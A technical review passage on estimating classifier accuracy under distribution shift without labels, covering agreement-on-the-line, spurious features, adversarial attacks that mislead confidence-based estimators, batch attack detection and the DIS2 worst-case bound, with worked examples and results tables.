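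The two-feature example shows why the method can succeed where plain disagreement fails. Suppose that several classifiers differ only in the weight they give the spurious feature. If the features agree on 90% of source inputs and on no target inputs, every classifier's error grows tenfold, and so does every pair's disagreement. Agreement then follows the same curve as accuracy, although the classifiers share most of their mistakes. But if u shrinks to between 0.2 and 1 and every classifier has a spurious weight above 1, every pair agrees on every target input. Perfect agreement suggests perfect accuracy, but the true accuracy is zero. (The formal fit breaks down in this case, because Φ⁻¹ of 100% is infinite.)

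### Can the linearity check detect a spurious feature?

Agreement can be almost perfectly linear even when accuracy moves in the opposite direction. For example, suppose models can use two cues that make their mistakes independently. A genuine cue is right for 80% of both source and target inputs. A spurious cue is right for 90% of source inputs but only 10% of target inputs.

Each of six models follows the spurious cue on a share s of inputs and the genuine cue on the rest, with s ranging from 0% to 50% in steps of 10 points. Models with a larger share follow the spurious cue on the same inputs as those with a smaller share, plus some more. Their accuracies are

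source accuracy = 80% + 10% × s

target accuracy = 80% − 70% × s

The cues conflict on 26% of source inputs and 74% of target inputs. Two models with shares s and s′ therefore disagree on 26% × |s − s′| of source inputs and 74% × |s − s′| of target inputs. Pairs that disagree more on source data also disagree more on target data. After the probit transformation, a straight line through the 15 pairs explains 99.9% of the variance, so the check passes easily. The resulting estimates are nevertheless wrong:

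| Share of inputs on which the model follows the spurious cue | Source accuracy | True target accuracy | ALine-S estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 80% | 49% |
| 30% | 83% | 59% | 55% |
| 50% | 85% | 45% | 60% |

The estimates rank these models in the wrong order. The model with the highest source accuracy, which a developer would normally choose, has an estimate 15 points too high. ALine-D gives similar figures because the agreement points lie close to the line.

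Agreement shows how often the cues conflict but not which cue is right, so in principle the check cannot rule out a spurious-feature failure. Baek and colleagues' results suggest that when agreement becomes less linear, accuracy usually does too, but that evidence depends on which shifts they tested.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, derive conditions under which a shift reliably reveals that a model depends on spurious features. Under these conditions, source and target accuracy should not have a strong positive correlation. Most leading benchmarks do show one, so they are poor tests of reliance on spurious features. Spurious features therefore do little harm overall on many of the shifts where agreement-on-the-line works well.

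### When higher source accuracy means lower target accuracy

In *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024), spurious features reversed the accuracy trend only when networks had also memorised incorrect training labels.

Sanyal and colleagues trained networks on Colored MNIST, where the task is to judge whether a handwritten digit is below five. The digit's colour also helps predict the label in the source data, but less so in the target data. They changed some of the training labels at random and trained the networks until they fitted every label, including the wrong ones. Networks with higher source accuracy also had higher target accuracy when few labels were wrong, but lower target accuracy when many were.

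The second experiment used satellite images of 30 kinds of places and objects. The researchers made geographic region a spurious feature by linking it to the label in the training data. They trained more than 400 networks with different architectures and settings:

| Training labels | Did the networks fit every training label? | Relation between source and target accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | yes | positive |
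| Random changes with probability 0.5 | yes | negative |
| Random changes with probability 0.5 | no | positive, but weaker |

The spurious feature alone was therefore not enough to reverse the trend. Stopping training early, using smaller networks or applying stronger regularisation (penalties that discourage complex solutions) prevented the reversal.

Sanyal and colleagues explain the result with a linear classifier. To memorise wrong labels, it gives small weights to many irrelevant features. These weights do little harm on source data, but a shift that moves many of the features in an unfavourable direction can change the prediction. Suppose that the classifier uses k irrelevant features, with weights between τ and M in size. Let C be the highest score on any source input that it assigns to the positive class. If the shift lowers the score by at least kτγ on average, and kτγ is at least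 C, the probability that a positive prediction becomes negative is at least

1 − exp( −k(τγ − C/k)² / (2σ²M²) )

γ measures how unfavourable the shift is, and σ measures how much it varies from one input to another. For example, if τ = M = 0.1, γ = 0.5, σ = 1 and C = 2, the lower bound is 22% with 50 irrelevant features and 99% with 100. In the simulations, more training data raised source accuracy but lowered target accuracy when some labels were wrong, because the classifier had more wrong labels to memorise.

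These experiments did not measure agreement between the networks, so it is unclear whether the linearity check would have detected the reversal. They do show that the upward trend in accuracy can depend on how the models are trained as well as on the target data.

The choice of models to include also matters. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) studied Camelyon17, a dataset of tissue images from different hospitals. They took ten networks trained from different random seeds and retrained the last layer of each for one to ten passes through the data. For nearly every network, longer retraining raised source accuracy slightly and lowered target accuracy.

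When Teney and colleagues plotted all ten networks together and kept only the versions with ten passes, the inverse trend disappeared. These versions had similar source accuracies but widely varying target accuracies. They also found inverse trends on four of five other datasets, including Waterbirds. They argue that earlier studies missed such trends because they compared models that were too similar. Even models with different architectures can learn similar solutions.

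An upward trend across the whole target dataset can also hide a downward trend within a large part of it. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained between 710 and 4,200 models for each task and recorded which target inputs each model got right. They then searched for the subset of these inputs on which accuracy was most negatively correlated with source accuracy. They measured the correlation again on other models to avoid finding a pattern peculiar to the models used in the search.

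| Target data | Number of inputs | Largest subset with a correlation below −0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from another hospital system | 71,433 | 55,000 (77%) |
| Online comments about other groups | 52,823 | 25,000 (47%) |
| Tissue images from one new hospital | 146,722 | 60,000 (41%) |
| Camera-trap photographs from a new place | 6,122 | 1,500 (25%) |
| Sketches (PACS) | 3,929 | 250 (6%) |

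On the chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 across all images but −0.60 in the subset of 55,000. General difficulty does not explain the result, because the correlation was near zero on the inputs that most models got wrong. Choosing the inputs furthest from the source data didn't find the subsets either.

The negative correlation weakened but remained when Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues searched with some architecture families and tested with others. This suggests that different kinds of network make some of the same mistakes, so a developer cannot assume that the errors of, for example, a convolutional network and a vision transformer are independent.

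The search selects the subsets with the worst trend, so they are not typical target data. It also needs labels, so an analyst without them cannot use it to find the problem. But a new hospital's patients could resemble one of these subsets, and a trend fitted on a broader mix of patients would then favour the wrong models.

### Ways to make the mistakes differ

Several methods try to prevent shared mistakes instead of merely checking for them. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles*, train an ensemble specifically to disagree with a classifier f where f is wrong:

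1. Train an ensemble with labelled source data and unlabelled target data.
2. Flag the target inputs on which the ensemble's majority answer differs from f's.
3. Use the majority answers as temporary labels for the flagged inputs, and train a new ensemble with them.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3. The share of inputs that remain unflagged is the estimated accuracy.

An ensemble can reveal a mistake even when none of its members gives the right answer, as long as their answers vary. This can happen when a photograph shows an object that was not in any model's training data. Training the next ensemble on the flagged inputs can help it find more mistakes. Chen, Liu and colleagues tested their method on 59 tasks and found that one version reduced the estimation error on camera-trap photographs by at least 70% compared with existing methods.

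The estimate is provably close to the true accuracy under three conditions. The ensemble must usually be right where f is right, and it must keep disagreeing with f on flagged inputs. On f's remaining mistakes, its predictions must be either correct or sufficiently varied. The last condition is the hardest to rely on, because an analyst without labels does not know where those mistakes are.

The two-feature example shows what can happen when it fails. If every ensemble member gives the spurious feature a weight above 1 and u never exceeds 1, the ensemble flags nothing when the features disagree. Self-training then has no mistakes to start from, and the accuracy estimate stays at 100%. The method can avoid this only if training produces some models that rely less on the spurious feature.

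Test-time adaptation instead adjusts the models to the unlabelled target data. One such method, TENT, changes a network's normalisation layers, which rescale its internal signals, to make its target predictions less uncertain. Kim, Sun and colleagues (2023) found in *Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line* that this can restore the linear trends. On Camelyon17, the share of variance explained by the line rose from 15% to 97% for agreement and from 33% to 97% for accuracy. On CIFAR-10 images with random noise, the error of the accuracy estimate fell from 12.0 to 2.3 points.

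Their explanation starts from a linear classifier with weights θ and two classes whose inputs follow normal distributions. The class means are μ and −μ, and both classes have covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the features vary. Its accuracy satisfies

Φ⁻¹(accuracy) = θ·μ / √(θᵀΣθ)

If a shift multiplies μ by α and Σ by γ², it multiplies the right-hand side by α/γ for every classifier, so all classifiers lie on one line with slope α/γ. Kim and colleagues found that adaptation brings real shifts closer to this simple scaling. With TENT, the average cosine similarity between the class means of the networks' embeddings on source images and those on noisy images rose from 0.69 to 0.99, where 1 means that they point in the same direction. The predicted slope was 0.75, close to the measured slope of 0.78.

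A reversed spurious feature violates this condition because it changes the direction of μ. Suppose μ changes from (1, 1) to (1, −1) and the features vary independently with a standard deviation of 1. Classifiers with weights (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1) both have a source accuracy of 91%, but their target accuracies are 67% and 33%, so no single line relating source accuracy to target accuracy can fit both.

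Adaptation might reduce this difference, but Kim and colleagues did not test shifts designed to reverse a spurious feature. It could also make the problem worse, since Chen, Wei and colleagues showed that self-training can increase a classifier's reliance on such a feature. Either way, the estimate applies to the adapted network, not the original.

Another option is to compare f with a reference model trained on other data. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* does this with CLIP or SigLIP, general-purpose models that learned from large collections of images with text. The method has three steps:

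1. Rescale the reference model's probabilities so that they match f's as closely as possible over the target data.
2. For each input, average the two models' probabilities, giving more weight to the more confident model.
3. Score how well f's probabilities match this average, and count the input as correct if the score exceeds a threshold fitted on source data.

Suppose f is 95% confident that an X-ray shows fluid, while the reference model gives clear lungs a probability of 70%. The average probability of fluid is then 67%, and the score is 0.66. If the reference model had also been 95% confident of fluid, the score would have been 0.91. Disagreement lowers the score, but f's confidence limits the drop because the average includes f's own probabilities.

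Across 18 sets of results, the version with CLIP had the lowest average MAE, at 6.5 points. COTT, the thresholded variant of COT, was next at 6.7, and the version with SigLIP had 7.3. Adding a reference model therefore reduced average MAE by at most about 0.2 points compared with COTT, which uses only f's outputs.

A reference model is most useful when it does not rely on the same spurious features as f, and training it on different data does not guarantee this. Chest tubes often accompany fluid at many hospitals, so models trained at different hospitals could all learn to use the tube to predict fluid. Benchmarks may also make general-purpose models look more independent of the source data than they are. When Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues tested such models on their selected subsets, source and target accuracy had correlations of 0.62 to 1.00. They warn against treating these correlations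 as evidence of robustness, because the models might have been trained on the public images used in the tests.

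## What do the estimators report on adversarial inputs?

On strongly attacked inputs, most label-free estimators report higher accuracy than on clean ones, even if the classifier gets every input wrong. An attacker with access to the classifier can make it give wrong answers with high confidence by altering the inputs slightly, and confidence-based estimators then count those answers as correct. Comparing the classifier with a second model often doesn't help, because the second model tends to make the same mistakes.

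### How an attack raises confidence

A linear classifier with two classes shows the mechanism. Its score is a weighted sum of the pixel values, and the sign of the score determines the class. As before, the margin is the size of the score, with a minus sign if the answer is wrong. With logistic confidence,

confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−|margin|))

A correctly classified input with a margin of 2 has a confidence of 0.88. An attack that lowers the margin by 1.5 reduces the confidence to 0.62 but leaves the answer correct. An attack that lowers the margin by 5 brings it to −3, so the answer is wrong with a confidence of 0.95. Confidence is lowest where the answer changes, and it rises again as the attack pushes the input further.

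Tiny alterations can have such large effects because they add up. If the attacker may change each pixel value by at most ε, the margin can fall by up to

ε × (sum of the absolute weights)

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values. If every weight has a size of 0.001, changing each value by 1 on a scale of 0 to 255 can lower the margin by 3.1. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically alter the margin by about 0.06.

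In a neural network, the attacker finds the harmful direction from the gradient, which gives the effect of each pixel on the loss. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, describe a basic iterative attack that repeats one small step:

next image = clip( current image + α · sign(gradient of the loss) )

Here α is the step size, and clipping keeps every pixel value within ε of the original. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is a closely related attack that usually starts from a random point within those limits. The loss is the negative logarithm of the true class's probability, so it keeps growing as that probability approaches zero. The attack therefore continues after the model's prediction has changed, and the remaining steps shift more probability to the wrong classes.

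*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) compared confidence on random pairs of clean and PGD-attacked images. The clean image had the higher confidence in 37% of pairs at ε = 2, 10.5% at ε = 4 and 2.3% at ε = 8, so under the strongest attack, high confidence was a sign that the image had been attacked.

To see what this does to accuracy estimates, suppose that margins on source data are normally distributed with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, and that an attack lowers every margin by the same amount:

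| Fall in margin | True accuracy | AC | DoC | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (source data) | 97.7% | 84.8% | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| 1 | 84.1% | 73.5% | 86.4% | 90.0% |
| 2 | 50.0% | 67.5% | 80.4% | 83.7% |
| 3 | 15.9% | 73.5% | 86.4% | 90.0% |
| 4 | 2.3% | 84.8% | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| 6 | 0.0% | 97.2% | 110.1% | 100.0% |

The estimates fall until half the answers are wrong, then rise while accuracy keeps falling. DoC's estimate exceeds 100% because the classifier is more confident on the attacked data than on the source data.

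If the two classes are equally common, an attack that lowers every margin by 4 moves nearly every input to the wrong class but leaves the distribution of the classifier's outputs the same as on source data. No estimator that uses only these outputs, including COT and the nuclear norm, can tell the attacked data from the source data.

### The projection-norm stress test

Yu and colleagues tested this on a real network by attacking every image in the CIFAR-10 test set with 20 steps of PGD, at attack sizes (ε) from 0.25 to 8. They converted each method's output into a predicted error using a straight line fitted on ordinary corruptions, such as blur and snow, for which they knew the true error. The table gives the results at selected attack sizes, in percent.

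| Attack size | True error | AC | ATC | Disagreement | Projection norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.6 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| 0.25 | 31.4 | 19.3 | 14.6 | 16.0 | 7.2 |
| 0.5 | 67.0 | 17.4 | 12.0 | 23.0 | 22.5 |
| 0.75 | 87.4 | 7.0 | 5.8 | 24.6 | 28.7 |
| 1.0 | 96.0 | −0.3 | 1.3 | 18.4 | 31.8 |
| 1.5 | 99.4 | −5.2 | −1.4 | 5.5 | 29.1 |
| 2.0 | 99.9 | −6.2 | −2.2 | −0.3 | 26.4 |
| 4.0 | 100.0 | −6.5 | −2.4 | not reported | 25.0 |
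| 8.0 | 100.0 | −6.5 | −2.4 | below 0 | 28.1 |

AC and ATC behave much as the linear example suggests. Their predicted errors are highest at sizes 0.25 and 0.5, between which the true error passes 50%, and then fall. They stop changing from size 4 because confidence has reached its maximum. The negative predicted errors occur because the network is more confident on the attacked images than on any of the corrupted ones, so the fitted line extends below zero.

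ATC predicts an error of 4.5% on clean images and 5.8% at size 0.75, but the true errors are 5.6% and 87.4%. Fitting a different line would not solve the problem, because any formula that converts ATC's output into an error has to give nearly the same answer for both sets of images.

Projection norm was the most accurate method overall, with a root-mean-square error of 66 points over all sizes, compared with 89 to 95 for the other methods. But at size 8 it predicted an error of 28.1% when the true error was 100%, and at size 0.25 it was the least accurate method. Using the highest predicted error at each size would not have helped much, since no method predicted an error above 31.8% at any size.

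Projection norm probably kept some of the signal because its retraining step uses the attacked images as well as the classifier's outputs. But its prediction stayed between 24% and 32% from size 1 onwards, which is also what it would predict for a moderate corruption.

Yu and colleagues aimed these attacks only at the classifier and did not optimise them to evade detection, but the estimators still failed. An attacker who also targets the estimator can do more damage, as a later section explains.

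The drop in true accuracy is typical of networks not trained to resist attacks. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reports that AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks, reduces the accuracy of nearly all such networks to below 10%.

### Why a second model makes the same mistakes

The disagreement estimate could work if an attack fooled only the model it was designed for. With two classes, if the attack makes the first model wrong on every input, the two models disagree exactly where the second is right. The estimated error is then 100% if the second model is still right on every input, but only 10% if the attack makes it wrong on 90% of them.

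Adversarial examples designed to fool one model often fool others too, which is called transfer. Kurakin and colleagues explain that attackers can use transfer against a model they cannot inspect, by designing the attack on a model of their own. They also found that attacks with many steps transfer somewhat less well than attacks with one step. PGD takes many steps, so it is not the most favourable attack for transfer, but Yu and colleagues' results suggest that it transferred very well between their networks. At size 2, the disagreement estimate was lower than on clean images, so the two networks must have agreed on almost every attacked image. The first network was wrong on 99.9% of these images, so both must usually have picked the same wrong class, even though there were ten classes. The networks probably shared more weaknesses than usual, because Yu and colleagues fine-tuned pre-trained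 networks instead of training each one from scratch.

Transfer also explains why disagreement first rises and then falls as an attack gets stronger. Suppose an image has a margin of 2 for both models, and the attack lowers the second model's margin by 80% as much as the first model's. The first model becomes wrong once its margin has fallen by 2, and the second becomes wrong once the first model's margin has fallen by 2.5, so the models disagree only between these two points. An attack that lowers the first model's margin by 5 leaves margins of −3 and −2, so both models give the same wrong answer with high confidence.

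As with shared spurious features, a second model helps only if its weaknesses differ from the first model's, which is hard to confirm without labelled examples of the attack.

### Detecting an attacked dataset

Yu and colleagues suggest that an attack on a whole dataset may be easier to detect than an attack on a single input, because the analyst can look for a pattern across many inputs. Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *USAD*, provide good evidence for this. Their test compares a batch of new images with a reference set of clean ones:

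1. Run both sets through the classifier and record the features that enter its final layer.
2. Measure how widely the features spread within each set, and how much each image's features vary when the image receives small amounts of random noise.
3. Combine the differences between the two sets into one number.
4. Shuffle the images between the sets many times and recompute the number. Raise an alarm if the original number is higher than 95% of the shuffled ones.

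The test's false-alarm rate is at most 5% when the new images come from the same distribution as the reference images. On CIFAR-10, it detected essentially every batch of ten images attacked with PGD perturbations of size 4. An older test, which mainly compares average features, detected 29% of these batches and 83% of batches of 50 attacked images.

Zhou and colleagues also compared their test with a detector that examines one image at a time, using an attack that tries to evade whichever detector it faces. The single-image detector caught none of the altered images, while the batch test flagged 44.8% of batches of 50. The two rates measure different things, but they support the idea that a batch contains evidence that a single image does not.

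Detection becomes much harder when the attacker alters only a few of the images. The next table shows how often the test raised an alarm for attacks of size 8, using 100 reference images:

| Share of images attacked | Batch of 100 | Batch of 500 | Batch of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 83.9% | 92.8% | 96.1% |
| 5% | 27.3% | 36.6% | 39.6% |
| 2% | 11.1% | 9.4% | 11.1% |
| 1% | 8.9% | 6.1% | 6.7% |

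At 1%, the test raises an alarm hardly more often than it would on clean data. Zhou and colleagues calculate that halving the attacked share requires about four times as large an effective sample, where

effective sample size = n · m / (n + m)

for n reference images and m new ones. With 100 reference images, the effective sample size can never exceed 100, however many new images arrive. An analyst who expects rare attacks therefore needs a larger reference set as well as a larger batch.

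Missing a rare attack has a limited effect on the accuracy estimate, because an attacker who alters 2% of the inputs can lower overall accuracy by at most two points. The harm may still be serious if those inputs matter most, such as fraudulent payments among millions of ordinary ones.

Weak attacks on every image are a greater problem for the estimate. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, an attack of size 1 made 96% of the answers wrong. At that size, the part of Zhou and colleagues' test that measures spread detected 65% of PGD batches of 50 images and 26% of AutoAttack batches, and the part that uses random noise detected 22% of the AutoAttack batches. Larger batches should improve these rates, and analysts who estimate accuracy usually have more than 50 images.

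An alarm also does not show how much accuracy has changed. The test responds to any difference that affects the spread of features or their sensitivity to noise, whether or not an attacker caused it. On CIFAR-10.1, a harmless shift, the two parts of the test raised alarms for 7.8% and 9.8% of batches. Zhou and colleagues could reduce these alarms to 1% by raising the thresholds and still detect more than 99% of PGD-attacked batches at size 4. To set such thresholds, however, an analyst needs examples of the harmless shifts to tolerate, and larger natural shifts may look more like an attack than CIFAR-10.1 does.

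*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* scored each image by how consistent the classifier's decision stayed under small alterations. For ordinary PGD attacks, this score ranked a clean image above an attacked one in 83% of pairs at attack size 2 and 73% at size 8. It beat confidence in all 42 runs at every attack size but, like the batch test, it detects attacks and does not estimate accuracy.

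### Adversarially trained classifiers

Adversarial training adds attacked images with their correct labels to the training data. In the linear example, this would favour smaller weights on the pixels that an attacker can exploit, so an attack of the same size would lower the margin less. Most inputs would then stay in the range where confidence and accuracy fall together. For example, if margins fell by 1 instead of 4, true accuracy would be 84.1%, while DoC would estimate 86.4% and ATC 90.0%.

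Adversarial training protects a network only against attacks that the training covers. Kurakin and colleagues trained an ImageNet network on one-step attacks and then tested it on attacks of size 8. Its accuracy was 74.5% on one-step attacks, compared with 27.2% for a standard network. On an iterative attack that pushed each image towards its least likely class, its accuracy was only 3.0%, compared with 1.8% for the standard network. They also found that training on a single attack size protected the network only at that size.

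*Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues, 2022) compared 71 adversarially trained networks with standard networks of the same architectures. On PGD-attacked CIFAR images, the standard networks were on average more confident when they were wrong than when they were right. The adversarially trained networks made fewer mistakes and were less confident in them.

The adversarially trained networks had an average calibration error of 0.27 on PGD-attacked CIFAR-10 images, compared with 0.68 for the standard networks. These figures may be unreliable, because the standard networks' error was also 0.67 on clean images, which seems far too high for networks that are confident and usually right. Grabinski and colleagues also warn that calibration error is hard to interpret when accuracy is below 50%. Their comparison of confidence in right and wrong answers is better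 evidence that adversarial training helps.

That benefit also depended on the attack. The adversarially trained networks' confidence helped identify mistakes under PGD, which many of them had effectively been trained against. Under an attack that alters images at random until the answer changes, their confidence identified mistakes about as poorly as that of standard networks.

Grabinski and colleagues did not test accuracy estimators, but their results suggest that AC and ATC should do better on adversarially trained networks under familiar attacks. The results give little reason to trust the estimates under new attacks. An attacker can also target confidence directly. *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (2024) shows that this can make confidence unreliable without changing accuracy, even for adversarially trained classifiers.

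### Newer estimators

There seems to be no published repeat of Yu and colleagues' test for the estimators of 2025 and 2026. Some newer papers do report results on "adversarial" datasets, but the word can mean something different. Peng, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Energy-based Automated Model Evaluation*, introduced meta-distribution energy (MDE), which summarises the classifier's raw scores over the whole target dataset. They converted it into an accuracy estimate by fitting a line on shifts with known accuracy. Their adversarial datasets consisted of natural photographs that had fooled a classifier and sentence pairs that people had written to mislead a language model. The table gives the MAE in percentage points:

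| Target data | AC | ATC | Disagreement | Projection norm | MDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult photographs | 14.9 | 15.7 | 11.0 | 12.9 | 3.6 |
| Misleading sentence pairs | 25.1 | 20.9 | 12.3 | 17.9 | 8.4 |

MDE did much better than the older methods here, but nobody had used the tested classifier's gradient to alter these inputs. Peng and colleagues' own stress tests covered new image distortions and unequal class sizes but did not include gradient attacks.

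There are reasons to expect MDE to fail under such attacks. It depends only on the classifier's outputs, so in the two-class example it would give the same result on source data as after an attack that lowers every margin by 4. Peng and colleagues' theory also leaves room for this failure. They relate MDE to the classification loss, and in the limit they consider, the difference for a single input is

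MDE − loss = (score of the true class − highest score) / T

where T is a positive temperature. The difference is zero when the answer is right and negative when it is wrong, so MDE understates the loss on every mistake. A mistake with a lead of 3 over the true class produces a gap of 3/T, and a stronger attack usually widens that lead.

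## Can a worst-case bound replace the estimate?

A worst-case bound prevents most overestimates, but it is often far below the true accuracy, and its protection depends on an assumption that can't be confirmed without target labels. Rosenfeld and Garg's bound, DIS2, gives the accuracy the classifier would have if the correct labels were about as unfavourable as is plausible.

### Deriving the bound

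The bound rests on the disagreement discrepancy of two classifiers, which is how much more often they disagree on target data than on source data:

Δ(f, g) = (share of target inputs with f ≠ g) − (share of source inputs with f ≠ g)

The derivation has four steps:

1. Treat the correct labels as a classifier, called the truth. Disagreeing with the truth is an error, so target error = source error + Δ(f, truth). This is exact, but nobody can compute Δ(f, truth) without target labels.
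2. Train a critic, g, to agree with f on source data and disagree with it on target data.
3. Assume that Δ(f, truth) is no larger than Δ(f, g). In words, the truth is no worse for f than the best critic found.
4. Add a margin for sampling error, because both terms come from finite samples.

With nₛ source examples and nₜ target examples, the result is

target error ≤ source error + Δ(f, g) + √( (nₛ + 4nₜ) · ln(1/δ) / (2 · nₛ · nₜ) )

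If the assumption is true, the bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ. The last term comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sum of independent quantities can stray from its expected value. The 4 appears because a source example can move the total by twice its weight, adding to it if f and the critic make the same mistake and subtracting from it if only the critic is wrong.

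Suppose an X-ray classifier is wrong on 8% of 5,000 labelled source images. The critic disagrees with it on 3% of those images and on 21% of 2,000 target images, so the discrepancy is 18 points. With δ = 1%, the sampling term is 5.5 points. The classifier's target error is at most 8 + 18 + 5.5 = 31.5%, so its accuracy is at least 68.5%. With only 68 target images, the size of the smallest test sets in Rosenfeld and Garg's benchmark, the sampling term would rise to 18.9 points and the guaranteed accuracy would fall to 55.1%.

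Rosenfeld and Garg's critics are linear classifiers. Their inputs are either the network's features, meaning the numbers that enter its final layer, or its logits, the raw scores for each class. On source inputs, the critic's training loss rewards it for matching f's predictions. On target inputs, the loss is proportional to

log( 1 + exp( critic's score for f's class − critic's mean score for the other classes ) )

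which falls as the critic moves away from f's prediction. With more than two classes, minimising this loss can miss the largest discrepancy and make the bound too optimistic, as Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*.

The discrepancy has to come from data the critic did not train on. Rosenfeld and Garg found that it averaged 83 points on the critics' training data but 33 points on held-out data. They train several critics and keep the one with the largest held-out discrepancy, which can only make the bound more conservative.

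### What the assumption replaces

The argument for the assumption is that the critic is chosen to make f's target error large, whereas the true labeling rule is not. Rosenfeld and Garg also argue from simplicity that if every reasonably simple rule that fits the source labels would give f a low target error, then f's error is more likely to be low than the true rule is to be very complicated.

In the medical test example from the first section, a worst-case bound holds under both covariate shift and label shift, while any single estimate must be wrong under at least one. The source error is 20%, and negative results make up 40% of the source data and 64% of the target data. The most damaging critic disagrees with f on every negative result, which gives a discrepancy of 24 points. Ignoring sampling error, the lower bound on target accuracy is therefore 56%. The true accuracy is 83% under covariate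 shift and 72% under label shift, both above the bound. The bound would fail if every test result in the target data were wrong, since accuracy would then be zero.

Older theory states this risk as a separate term. In the classical bound that Stavropoulos (2026) describes in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*,

target error ≤ source error + largest discrepancy + λ

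where λ is the lowest combined source and target error that any one rule in the chosen class can achieve. It is large when no single rule suits both datasets, and it cannot generally be estimated without target labels. DIS2 drops λ and relies on the assumption about the critic instead.

Some older bounds are also too loose to use because they must hold for every classifier in a class. Rosenfeld and Garg give an example in which a straight line separates the source inputs from the target inputs. The older bounds then allow 100% error for any classifier. DIS2 allows about 50% for the classifier being evaluated, because a linear critic that agrees with it on the source data can disagree with it on at most about half of the target data.

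Stavropoulos tightens the classical bound in another way, with a quantity called shift multiaccuracy error. For two classes, it is the maximum over all rules g of

(share of target inputs with f ≠ g) − (source error of g)

Target error is at most this maximum plus λ, which is still unknown. This bound uses the true source labels to measure how well g fits the source data, whereas DIS2 uses f's predictions. In the X-ray example, the critic would contribute 21 − 6 = 15 points if its source error were 6%, compared with 8 + 18 = 26 under DIS2. Another rule might contribute more, but the maximum can never exceed the source error plus the largest discrepancy.

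### Coverage and tightness

Rosenfeld and Garg tested DIS2 on the same benchmark as AC, DoC, ATC and COT. The table gives the results at δ = 1% for networks without domain-adversarial training.

| Critic's inputs | Coverage | Mean overestimate where the bound failed | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features | 100% | none | 28.1 points |
| Logits | 98.9% | 0.1 points | 14.9 points |
| Logits, without the sampling term | 75.6% | 7.7 points | 8.9 points |

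ATC had an MAE of 6.7 points but a coverage of only 29%. Nearly all of DIS2's error is underestimation, which is the safe direction. For a classifier with a true accuracy of 90%, a typical DIS2 guarantee would be about 75% with logits and 62% with features. Lowering ATC's estimates by a constant gave a similar MAE but left much larger overestimates.

Logits give a tighter bound than features because they leave the critic fewer ways to disagree with the network, which has only one logit per class but may have hundreds of features. This restriction helps as long as the critic can still find a rule that implies at least as large a drop in accuracy as the true labels do.

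The bound may hold so often partly because of its sampling term. Without that term, it failed on about a quarter of the shifts, by an average of 7.7 points (last row of the table). Some of those failures could be sampling noise, since some test sets were very small. In others, the truth may really have been worse than the critic's worst case, with the sampling term large enough to cover the difference. The term shrinks as the samples grow, so high coverage on small test sets doesn't guarantee high coverage on large ones.

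Target labels can settle the matter for a particular shift. Rosenfeld and Garg show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the assumption must be true if

observed target error ≤ source error + Δ(f, g) − √( 2(nₛ + nₜ) · ln(1/δ) / (nₛ · nₜ) )

The test used a δ of one in a million and excluded test sets with fewer than 500 examples. The assumption passed on 55.7% of the remaining shifts with features and on 25.7% with logits. The test is strict, so the assumption may still hold where it fails the test. In the X-ray example, the observed error would have to be 12.1% or lower to pass, although the bound allows 31.5%. The evidence for the tighter version of DIS2 is therefore mostly its record of coverage, since the test directly confirmed the assumption on only about a quarter of these shifts.

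Rosenfeld and Garg also tried to find out from unlabelled data how far they could restrict the critic. They gave it fewer and fewer of the main directions in which the features vary, which tightened the bound until it became invalid. Around that point, the critic also became harder to train. On the full features it quickly learned to agree with f on source data, but with few directions its agreement rose slowly and unevenly. They measured this with a validity score:

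score = highest source agreement reached / total movement in agreement up to that point

If agreement rises from 60% to 90% to 97%, the total movement, counting the first 60, is 97, and the score is 1. If it goes from 60% to 80%, back to 70% and then to 90%, the score is 90/110 = 0.82. Accepting predictions with lower scores gave a gradual trade between tightness and validity:

| Predictions used | MAE | Coverage |
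|---|---|---|
| DIS2 on logits, for comparison | 15 points | 99% |
| Score above 0.95 | 14 points | 96% |
| Score above 0.9 | 13 points | 88% |
| Score above 0.8 | 10 points | 73% |

The first step lowers MAE by one point but also lowers coverage by three, and the later steps lose more coverage for each point of MAE. The score is a rough guide, and Rosenfeld and Garg say it was the first measure they tried.

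### Why domain-adversarial training defeats the critic

The bound is much less reliable after domain-adversarial training, which makes source and target data harder to tell apart. A critic must tell them apart to agree with f on one and disagree with it on the other.

Any critic can serve as a detector of target data. Label an input "source" if f and the critic agree on it, and "target" if they disagree. When half of the inputs come from each dataset, this detector's accuracy is

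½ × (source agreement) + ½ × (target disagreement) = (1 + Δ) / 2

A critic with a discrepancy of 18 points identifies which dataset an input came from 59% of the time. If training removes so much information that no detector can do this more than 55% of the time, no critic can have a discrepancy above 10 points. Apart from the sampling term, the bound then cannot exceed the source error by more than 10 points, even if the classifier is wrong on every target input.

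In Rosenfeld and Garg's experiments, coverage on logits fell from 98.9% to 75% for these networks, and the overestimates averaged 4.8 points. Coverage on features stayed at 100%, with an MAE of 19.2 points, so the training had not removed every usable difference. Even at 75%, coverage on logits was far better than that of the older estimators.

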